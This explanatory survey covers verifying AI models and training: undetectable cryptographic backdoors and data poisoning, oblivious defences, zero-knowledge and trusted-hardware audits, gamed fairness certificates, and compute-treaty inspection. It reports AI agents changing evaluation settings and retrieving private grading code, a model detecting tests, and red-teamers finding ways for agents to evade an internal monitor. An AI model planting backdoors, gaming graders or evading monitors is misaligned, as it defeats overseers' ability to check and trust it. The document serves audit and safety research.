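The black-box theorem shows that, whatever procedure a developer uses to train a classifier, an attacker can produce a version with a backdoor that no feasible black-box tester can detect. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, so it would hold even in Minicrypt, where public-key encryption is impossible. Seeing inputs that others have altered to trigger the backdoor does not help anyone alter a new one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered and original models disagree, even by reading the weights. The weights may still show that someone has added something, so a white-box auditor might discover that a backdoor exists without being able to trigger it.

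The white-box theorem covers only random Fourier features, a type of network with one hidden layer. The developer picks that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. No feasible test can detect the backdoor in such a network, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems on unstructured lattices are hard, and November's results on structured lattices do not weaken that assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another single-layer network, assuming that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables (sparse PCA).

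This white-box backdoor is well hidden but not very powerful. Anyone who sees one application before and after it was altered can work out how to alter any other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can fool the lattice-based version more effectively than its creator can with the key.

The white-box theorem nevertheless shows a gap in proofs of training. The company can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a proof that it ran the algorithm correctly would be valid for the altered model too. Making the company commit to its random numbers beforehand does not help, because it can commit to bad ones. The auditor has to contribute some of the randomness. For example, the company could commit to one number, the auditor could then announce another,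 and the training run could derive its randomness from the sum. This works only if the client already knows which algorithm and data the company should use, so it does not help a client who relies on the company's expertise to choose them.

A backdoor can survive when clients train a purchased model further on their own data, as they often do. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. A client who compared the weights before and after training would notice that they hadn't changed, which is suspicious.

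### Does later work reach language models?

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates them afterwards. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before, but its code does not reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. The method is far too slow for practical use. The honest models used for comparison must also be obfuscated, so the theorem does not apply to a language model released in the usual, unobfuscated form. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

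Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor without using obfuscation, and their method allows networks with many layers. The backdoor pairs every input with a very different one that gets almost the same output, which could make an image-matching system accept a false match. The altered and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess which is which. Without the key, finding such a pair is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. The trainer could also use the key openly, to prove having trained the model.

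The theorem guarantees that a tester has little advantage only if the first layer compresses its input a great deal. If the layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a small image network with n = 784 and m = 256, which gives 0.57. A tester with that advantage could be right 78% of the time, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of that size. Limiting the advantage to 1% would require about 10,000-fold compression. Bogdanov and colleagues think that much stronger backdoors may still be undetectable to testers with feasible computing power, but have not proved it.

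| Result | Models covered | What the tester may use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one random hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, obfuscated after training | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
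| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restrictions on later layers and inputs | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from exploiting it |

None of the white-box theorems covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. One obstacle is that the game needs a known honest procedure for comparison. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proofs meet this need by using weights with a known random distribution. Training changes a language model's weights in ways that nobody can describe so simply. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) instead try to extend the theory to image classifiers that are already trained. The second paper also discusses an earlier backdoor for language models. Nobody can feasibly trigger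 this backdoor without the key, even with the weights, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who has the weights.

The most common attack on language models is to poison the training data with examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method cannot give the attacker a cryptographic advantage if the secret enters training only through the labels on the examples. If 5,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, an auditor with 5,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach a trigger condition that is too hard for the auditor to learn.

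Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger conditions that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When learning the condition required solving a problem closely related to LWE, neither did better than chance.

This is encouraging for defenders, but the theorem only concerns reconstructing the trigger condition from labelled triggers, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has none. The theorem does not address detecting a backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as the cryptographic attacks do.

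### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters on a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably block everything harmful if they are weaker than the model. This limits how much such filters can help a company that cannot inspect its model well enough.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Its method runs the model on random inputs and combines the outputs, so the model never receives the input that the attacker may have corrupted.

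Suppose an insurer's model should quote a price of 3a + 2b + 10 euros, where a and b are two numbers describing a customer, each between 0 and 10. The insurer knows that the price should follow a linear formula, but not which one. For a customer with a = 4 and b = 6, the right price is €34, but a backdoor makes the model quote €5. The insurer draws a random straight line through the point (4, 6), gets the model's prices at two other points on the line, and calculates the price they imply at (4, 6). It repeats this with other lines.

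| First point and quote | Second point and quote | Implied price at (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 7): €42 | (10, 9): €58 | €34 |
| (3, 8): €35 | (2, 10): €36 | €34 |
| (6, 4): €36 | (8, 2): €70, which should be €38 | €2 |

In the first row, (6, 7) is one step away from the customer and (10, 9) is three steps away in the same direction. The price rises by €16 over the two steps between them, or €8 a step, so going one step back from €42 at (6, 7) gives €34 for the customer. The third line hit another corrupted point. The insurer takes the median of the three results, which is €34.

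The attacker cannot corrupt most of the lines without making the model visibly inaccurate. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, a line gives a bad result with probability at most 2%. With 11 lines, the median can be wrong only if at least six are bad, and the probability of that is about 3 in 100 million. This calculation assumes that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range. If the insurer favoured points close to the customer, an attacker could corrupt that whole neighbourhood with little effect on overall accuracy. The 2022 paper considers a defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input, but it fails for the same reason against an attacker who plans for it.

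Real prices are only roughly linear, and the calculation magnifies small errors. The basic method multiplies the guaranteed margin of error by 20 times the number of input variables. With 100 variables, a one-cent error could become a €20 error, and the attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. An improved version reduces both problems, but it needs some fresh data with correct answers and assumes the noise in those answers is not malicious.

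Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for simple rules such as shallow decision trees. The attacker can build any malicious behaviour into the model, provided that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. But the defender has to know the general form of the true answers and the distribution of the inputs. If knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the others, removing a backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model. The methods do not yet extend to language models, because nobody knows how to replace a question such as "Is this contract safe to sign?" with random questions whose answers combine into the right answer.

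### What an auditor can conclude

The 2022 paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk. The proof fully supports this for auditors who can only query the model. No number of queries lets them certify that an untrusted developer has left no backdoor. For auditors who have the weights, the conclusion is proved only for particular networks. It may also be true of ordinary language models, but until someone proves that, auditors have good reason to ask for the weights.

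The theorems show that some altered models would pass every efficient test, but they are not evidence that any real developer has altered a model. An auditor who suspects an alteration would have to look at how the developer trained the model, including where the random numbers came from.

Testing is still useful because most bad behaviour is not cryptographically hidden. Developers introduce faults by accident, and attackers often use crude triggers. If a model gives dangerous advice on 1% of ordinary medical questions, testing it on a few hundred random ones will probably expose the problem, even if the model also contains a backdoor.

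## From a verified computation to a claim about a model

Auditors cannot rule out every hidden backdoor, but companies still have to decide whether to release their models. Suppose a company says its model is safe enough to deploy because it refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. That conclusion depends on several claims, and cryptography can verify only some of them.

| Link in the chain | What a proof or attestation can show | What needs other evidence |
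|---|---|---|
| The test ran correctly | The agreed program produced this score | Whether the program grades answers sensibly |
| It ran on this model | The weights match a published commitment | Very little |
| The model had not been prepared for the questions | The company committed to the weights before the auditor drew the questions | Whether the questions had leaked |
| The test measures safety | Nothing | Expert judgment, and comparison with harm in real use |
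| The deployed model is the tested one | An answer came from weights with the same commitment | Whether the surrounding instructions, tools and filters are the same |
| The model behaves in use as it did under test | Nothing | Monitoring of real use, and study of the model itself |

A proof with a 2^−100 chance of error adds little if there is one chance in five that the test measures the wrong thing.

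### Proving that a test ran as claimed

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) attach a SNARK proof to the model's answer to each test question. Every proof includes a hash of the secret weights, so anyone can confirm that the same model gave all the answers and then add up the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can demand a proof for it and compare its hash with the one in the evaluation proofs. The provider can reply to customers immediately and produce any proofs afterwards.

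In 2024 this worked only for tiny models. A proof took 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with about 20,000 weights. For a language model with 250,000 weights, it took 46 minutes per token and needed a 219-gigabyte key file. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken 32 days. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, but FlashProve has since made that judgment out of date. At FlashProve's batch rate, one GPU would need about half an hour for 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each, including the answers, once the provider had committed to the weights.

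A provider that fears copying can prove its total score without publishing every answer, but the total can hide uneven performance. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals that it works much better on white and male faces. An outsider would need the individual answers to discover this.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to questions about training data. In its system, ZkAudit, the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request the result of any calculation on the data or weights, and the provider returns it with a proof. For example, a photographer could learn whether a training set contains anything resembling their pictures without seeing the set.

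That audit cost $108 for 1,020 photographs of flowers. The researchers also checked whether a film recommender was suppressing an item, by estimating the item's rank from random samples. Estimating it to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. In the most expensive audit, which cost $8,456, they trained the recommender twice to see how a change to its inputs or settings affected the recommendations. All the models were small. The image classifiers were versions of MobileNet v2, which has about 3.5 million weights at its standard size.

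Trusted hardware can handle larger models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights inside a secure environment on Amazon's servers. The auditor uploads an encrypted test and the company uploads encrypted weights, so neither can read what the other uploaded. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and a public log records it. When customers use the model later, another secure environment loads only weights with the same hash and signs each answer together with the score. Keeping the test secret also protects the third link in the chain, because a company cannot train its model on questions it has never seen.

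The test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Running the model on a CPU caused most of this 48-fold difference, multiplying the cost by about 22. The secure environment roughly doubled it. GPUs with confidential computing should remove most of the extra cost.

To fit the model into memory, the researchers compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice exam, while a 16-bit version on the GPU scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a company attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that a test of one can stand in for a test of the other. This substitution is risky because the attestation establishes only the compressed model's origin, and the gap in scores suggests that the two models behave differently. An auditor should insist on testing the version that customers will use.

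*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that people may want to recheck later without trusting any hardware. It recommends sampling for services that handle many requests, and trusted hardware where everyone trusts the chipmaker.

### A valid certificate for an unfair lender

Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, compares the rates at which a model approves members of two groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of men and 40% of women. For the fairness test, the lender picks 60 approved and 40 rejected applicants from each group. The gap on this dataset is zero, and the lender can prove that in zero knowledge. The proof is valid and the statement is true, but it would mislead anyone who took it to describe the lender's business, where the gap is 40 percentage points.

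The auditor can choose the applicants instead, but that is not enough if the lender sees them before committing to a model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how a dishonest lender could take advantage:

1. The lender copies the auditor's applicants into its training data and gives each a random decision, so that it approves about half of each group.
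2. It surrounds each of them with slightly altered copies, whose decisions depend only on sex.
3. It trains a decision tree on this data in the ordinary way. The tree treats the auditor's applicants evenly and discriminates against nearly everyone else.

In experiments, the gap was close to zero in the audit and close to 100 percentage points on other applicants. A similar attack on accuracy audits produced a model that scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh cases from the same population. A proof of training would not expose the lender, because the lender followed the training procedure exactly. Common statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data can also fail, because the lender can add more copies of the audit data to the training data until the two datasets look alike.

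Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They do not dispute the cryptography in any of them. Three of the six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses public test data, as the schemes' designers suggest. The remedy is for the lender to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases at random. Suppose an auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, tests 10,000 fresh cases, and passes any model with a measured error rate of up to 7%. A model whose true error rate exceeds 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor needs new cases for every audit, because the lender has seen the old ones.

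Other researchers avoid test datasets. *FairProof* (2024) issues a certificate for each decision, in a little over a minute on a standard set of German credit records. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness score from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population. If those statistics come from the lender's private records, however, the lender is again choosing the data.

Certificates of differential privacy have a similar weakness. A company can prove that it added enough noise to hide any single record, but if it put ten copies of one patient's record into the data, the noise would be too weak to hide that patient. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record to prevent duplicates, but they leave the design of such a system to future work.

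A lender can be unfair even if its approval rates for men and women are honestly measured and equal. For example, it would have demographic parity if it approved the most creditworthy half of its male applicants and a random half of its female applicants. Whether parity is the right measure is a question about lending and justice that no proof about the model can settle.

### Leaked grading code and models that recognize tests

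The chain can fail at an AI laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An attestation could expose the changed settings if its measurements covered them, because the hash would no longer match the one the auditor had approved.

The leaked grading code is a harder problem, because no signature or proof can establish that nobody has copied a file. If a later model learns from the code what the graders reward, it can score well without being any safer. The test will still run correctly on the right weights, with a valid attestation. Someone has to notice the leak and write a new test.

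The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate article, reports more signs that the model detected it was being tested. A model that detects a test does not necessarily behave worse outside it, but a good score becomes weaker evidence of how the model will behave once deployed. A proof that the deployed weights are the tested weights does not solve this problem, because the same weights can respond differently to inputs that look like a test.

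Auditors can get better evidence from real use. If a company commits to its logs and an auditor finds no dangerous answer in 300 randomly chosen conversations, then probably fewer than 1% of conversations contain one, by the same arithmetic as for falsified answers. But this estimate applies only to the period and users sampled, and only if the auditor can recognize a dangerous answer.

### Proving that a model is nearly the best available

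A company can train a model exactly as promised and still get a poor one, because the data was bad or the training went wrong. A proof of training would still be valid. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes proving something about the quality of the trained model.

A model's error here is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a randomly drawn case. The verifier should accept a model only if its error is at most ε above the lowest error that any model of an agreed type could achieve. A dishonest prover must have little chance of getting a worse model accepted, even with unlimited computing power, so the guarantee does not depend on a computational hardness assumption.

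In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a buyer who finds that a seller's model is 80% accurate. The buyer can confirm that figure with several hundred labelled cases. It is much harder to find out whether a better model was possible. The data may be so noisy that 80% is excellent, or the seller may have done a bad job.

For some types of model, the seller can prove that nothing much better exists. Suppose a bank wants a rule that approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff, and the seller's best rule is wrong about 15% of applicants. The seller points out two groups:

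- 14% of applicants earn less than €20,000 and would repay.
- Another 14% earn more than €50,000 and would default.

A cutoff of €50,000 or lower approves everyone in the second group, and a higher cutoff rejects everyone in the first. Every cutoff is therefore wrong about at least 14% of applicants, so the error rate of the seller's rule is within one percentage point of the best cutoff's. The bank only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which it can do with a modest random sample.

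Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules that join d separate cutoffs. The number of labelled cases needed is roughly proportional to d for learning such a rule and to √d for checking one. With 10,000 cutoffs, ignoring constants and logarithms, learning takes 10,000 cases and checking takes 100. The check gives a slightly weaker guarantee, that the error is at most about twice the lowest possible. They also found a type of model for which checking takes about as many cases as learning, so a buyer cannot assume that checking will take fewer.

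In another of their protocols, the verifier chooses cases and asks the prover to label them. It includes some whose labels it already knows, without revealing which, and this lets it catch a prover that lies. The verifier can then check models that would be hard to learn from random cases alone, assuming that a problem closely related to LWE is hard.

All these protocols need correctly labeled cases drawn from the population on which the model will be used. A bank can get labels for a lending model because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid. But nobody has a representative sample of every situation in which a general-purpose AI model will be used, or an agreed label for each possible response.

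### Models that prove each answer

A model's average accuracy is little help in judging a single answer. If an AI tutor gets 90% of algebra problems right, a student still doesn't know whether to believe its next answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train models to accompany each answer with a proof that a simple, human-written program can check. For every question, the program must reject a wrong answer with high probability, no matter which model or person produced it.

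They tried this with a small model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. It can prove this by supplying two more numbers, −1 and 3. The program confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 12, the program's check would have failed because 12 does not divide 30. If it had answered 3, no pair of numbers would have satisfied the equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

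One online summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports that the best version of the model proved 96% of its answers. For the other 4%, users learn that they should not rely on the answer. This kind of proof shows that an answer is right even if someone swapped the model, whereas a SNARK of inference shows that a particular model gave an answer, which may be wrong.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate examples of successful proofs, or it can generate its own and learn from those the checking program accepts. AI developers now widely use a version of the second method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But if the checking program has a gap, this method rewards the model for exploiting it.

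The guarantee requires a formal definition of a correct answer. Without one, nobody could write the verifier or prove that it rejects incorrect answers. Such a definition exists for arithmetic but not for a question like "Is this medical advice safe?" A doctor could act as the verifier, but the theorem would not apply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, whereas people reviewing an AI's answer make mistakes.

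Proofs can still cover well-defined parts of a model. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) examines small trained components, used with three language models, that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements. The researchers proved that all 23 components that had learned the task answer correctly on chains of any length, under stated conditions. Their method rejected a component that had passed 3,000 random tests. It reached the right answer if it ran long enough, but on chains of four or more statements, the language model read its output before it had finished. The proofs assume that each component receives the right input, and the researchers could only measure how often the language model supplies it.

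### Statements that people must read

Mathematicians face the same problem in a milder form. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its premises, but a person still has to check that the theorem means what it is meant to. *ATLAS* (2025) trains AI models to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Mathematicians reviewed some of the translations for meaning as well as grammar and found errors.

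One of the translated problems gives two whole numbers with x > y > 0 and x + y + xy = 80, and asks for a proof that x = 26. If a translator mistakenly added the condition x < 0, Lean would accept a proof that x = 26, but it would also accept a proof that x = 1,000, because anything follows from contradictory premises.

A mathematician can catch this mistake by reading the one-line theorem statement, however long the proof is. That is why Lean is so useful for checking AI-written mathematics. Nobody has written such a statement for "this model is safe enough to deploy". A company could choose a narrower statement, such as "the model never outputs a string on this list", but people would then have to judge how much of the original claim it covers.

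### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some AI companies now let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

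People with this kind of access can find problems that nobody thought to write into a proof. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, though it has since started. A valid proof that the monitor worked correctly on every record it received would not have revealed that these runs were unmonitored.

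Evaluators can also look for results that a company has left out. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test. If the company runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 64%, and it can publish that run with a valid attestation. A public log of runs would expose this, but only if the log is complete. Someone who can talk to the staff and see the company's computing records can judge that much better than an outsider. They can also ask who has seen the test questions, and whether the test resembles the work customers will give the model.

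Embedded evaluators still benefit from cryptography, because they cannot tell which weights a server is running by looking at it, and employees who tell them may be mistaken.

Outsiders, in turn, have to trust the evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A reader therefore cannot be sure that a published report includes the most important finding. If the evaluators also published a cryptographic commitment to the full text, a regulator or court that later obtained the original could check it against the commitment.

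## Verifying what computation a developer did not run

Evaluators inside a laboratory can examine the work it shows them. But if a law or treaty forbids some work altogether, such as any training run above 10^26 operations, inspectors have to establish that the laboratory did not do it.

Suppose a developer trains a permitted model in one data centre and proves every step. It either leaves a second data centre idle or uses it to train a forbidden model. The proofs from the first data centre are identical in both cases, so they cannot show how the second was used. A better proof system would not help, because every proof is already valid. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that companies could publish records of their training runs without proving that they had disclosed every run.

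The inspector therefore needs a complete account of the hardware. If the inspector knows of every chip, and permitted work explains all of its time, no time is left for a forbidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims:

- The developer did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
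- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster of chips.

Proofs, re-runs and attestations mostly support the first claim, and evaluations support the second. A developer who cheats will target whichever claim is checked least reliably, so the whole system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check.

Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, data or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up hardly any space. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise describes computing power as necessary for frontier AI and detectable.

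### Snapshots and random inspections

Shavit's scheme combines hashes with physical inspections:

1. Governments count AI chips at the factories and keep a directory of who owns each one. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and records a hash of the copy. With a fixed schedule, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
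3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. The owner has to produce them, and the inspectors check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and the weights saved along the way. At first it hands over only hashes of these.
5. The developer loads the transcript into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster re-runs parts of the training, checks that they lead to the snapshot, and reports whether the run followed the rules.

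Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year. At 10^15 operations a second each, they complete about 1.27 × 10^26 operations. An inspected chip has a 4% chance of being part of the secret run and, if it is, a 95% chance of having saved a snapshot in the past 30 days, so each inspection has about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. Sixty inspections spread over the year give a 90% chance of catching it. A run of 10^25 operations needs fewer chips, so the same chance of catching it would require about 770 inspections.

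Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find runs of 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the same job would now take roughly twice as many inspectors. Detection is guaranteed only for runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a snapshot from early in a forbidden run looks just like one from a permitted run.

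Nobody has a provably secure way to do step 5. As with proof-of-learning, a developer might forge a record that passes the check. Here, the developer knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests making the developer commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot know which weights a snapshot will capture. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

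Step 3 depends on tampering to leave visible damage, but at least one of the 2025 attacks on server memory reportedly leaves none. Older chips may lack the necessary security features, and some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that the scheme cannot yet reliably distinguish from training. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

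### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their proposal keeps Shavit's chip tracking, inspections and partial re-runs.

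| Measure | Cryptographic part | Physical or human part |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A log can expose altered entries | People count chips at factories and confirm where they are |
| Records made by the chip | Hashes and signatures fix what the chip recorded | The chip must be free of tampering |
| Re-running declared work | Hashes tie the data and weights to earlier declarations | Both sides must trust the machines that do the re-run |
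| Network taps | Hashes fix what crossed the wire | Someone must find every wire and protect the taps |
| Power measurement | Signatures can protect the readings | Meters must cover every cable |
| Inspections | None | Inspectors need access to the buildings |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | None | Someone must know about the violation and reveal it |

Inspectors cannot work out the number of operations from power measurements alone, because a chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software. They can instead estimate how long the declared work should have taken. If they assume that the developer reaches 40% of the theoretical speed but it secretly reaches 50%, the declared work takes only four-fifths of the expected time. In a declared cluster of 100,000 chips, that frees capacity equal to 20,000 chips. If they assume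 50% and an honest developer reaches only 40%, a fifth of its time looks unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore consider power sensors most suitable where a fairly small amount of undeclared work would do little harm.

Network taps make it harder to get undeclared data out of a declared cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), taps hash everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it against the declared work. A separate gateway device removes hidden signals that such checks would miss. A secret training run would be of little use, because the developer could not get the model out through the tapped wires. The conference version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), does not cover undeclared hardware.

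Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden data centre as well as a hidden run. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%, compared with 26% for 30 people. A state can make a report less likely by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed.

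### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

The times in the table are based on each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 40% of the speed in Shavit's calculations, and on large clusters working as efficiently as small ones. At that speed, 10,000 chips complete 10^26 operations in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. The table also gives the times for 10^24 and 10^27 operations, the lowest and highest outright limits in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

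| Hidden chips | Approximate power | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Satellite images also become unreliable for finding data centres below about 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt data centre needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

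These results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think that hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A state might try building under water, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it unclear whether this is feasible at the scale of frontier training. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have the experience to build such a site, and that those companies' staff could report it.

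Chip records are too incomplete to rule out a hidden cluster. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but have located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. A single owner of all of those chips could complete 10^26 operations in three days, but many of them probably belong to small, ordinary businesses.

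Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can escape official controls. At about $30,000 for an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million, and $1 billion would buy about 33,000. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, describes sales to China worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia as calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Even smuggling on that small a scale would be enough to supply 10,000 chips, which are 0.05% of the world's stock.

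Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese companies. Remote access poses a different problem for inspectors than smuggling does, because a registry could list servers like these at the right address without showing who uses them or what for.

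These smuggling cases suggest that a registry based on sales records would miss enough chips for a secret training cluster. They are not evidence that anyone has built one, because smuggling evades American export rules, and a government that joined a treaty might declare the smuggled chips.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

Arms control has a similar problem with warheads. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, past negotiations focused on missiles, bombers and submarines, partly because inspecting a warhead might reveal secrets. A country that promises to dismantle warheads could therefore present fakes. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare a warhead with a known genuine one without revealing the design of either.

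In the procedure shown in slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), the country being inspected, the host, first secretly loads two detector arrays with a "negative" of the genuine warhead. The inspector then decides at random which array goes behind which object, and sends neutrons through each object onto the array behind it.

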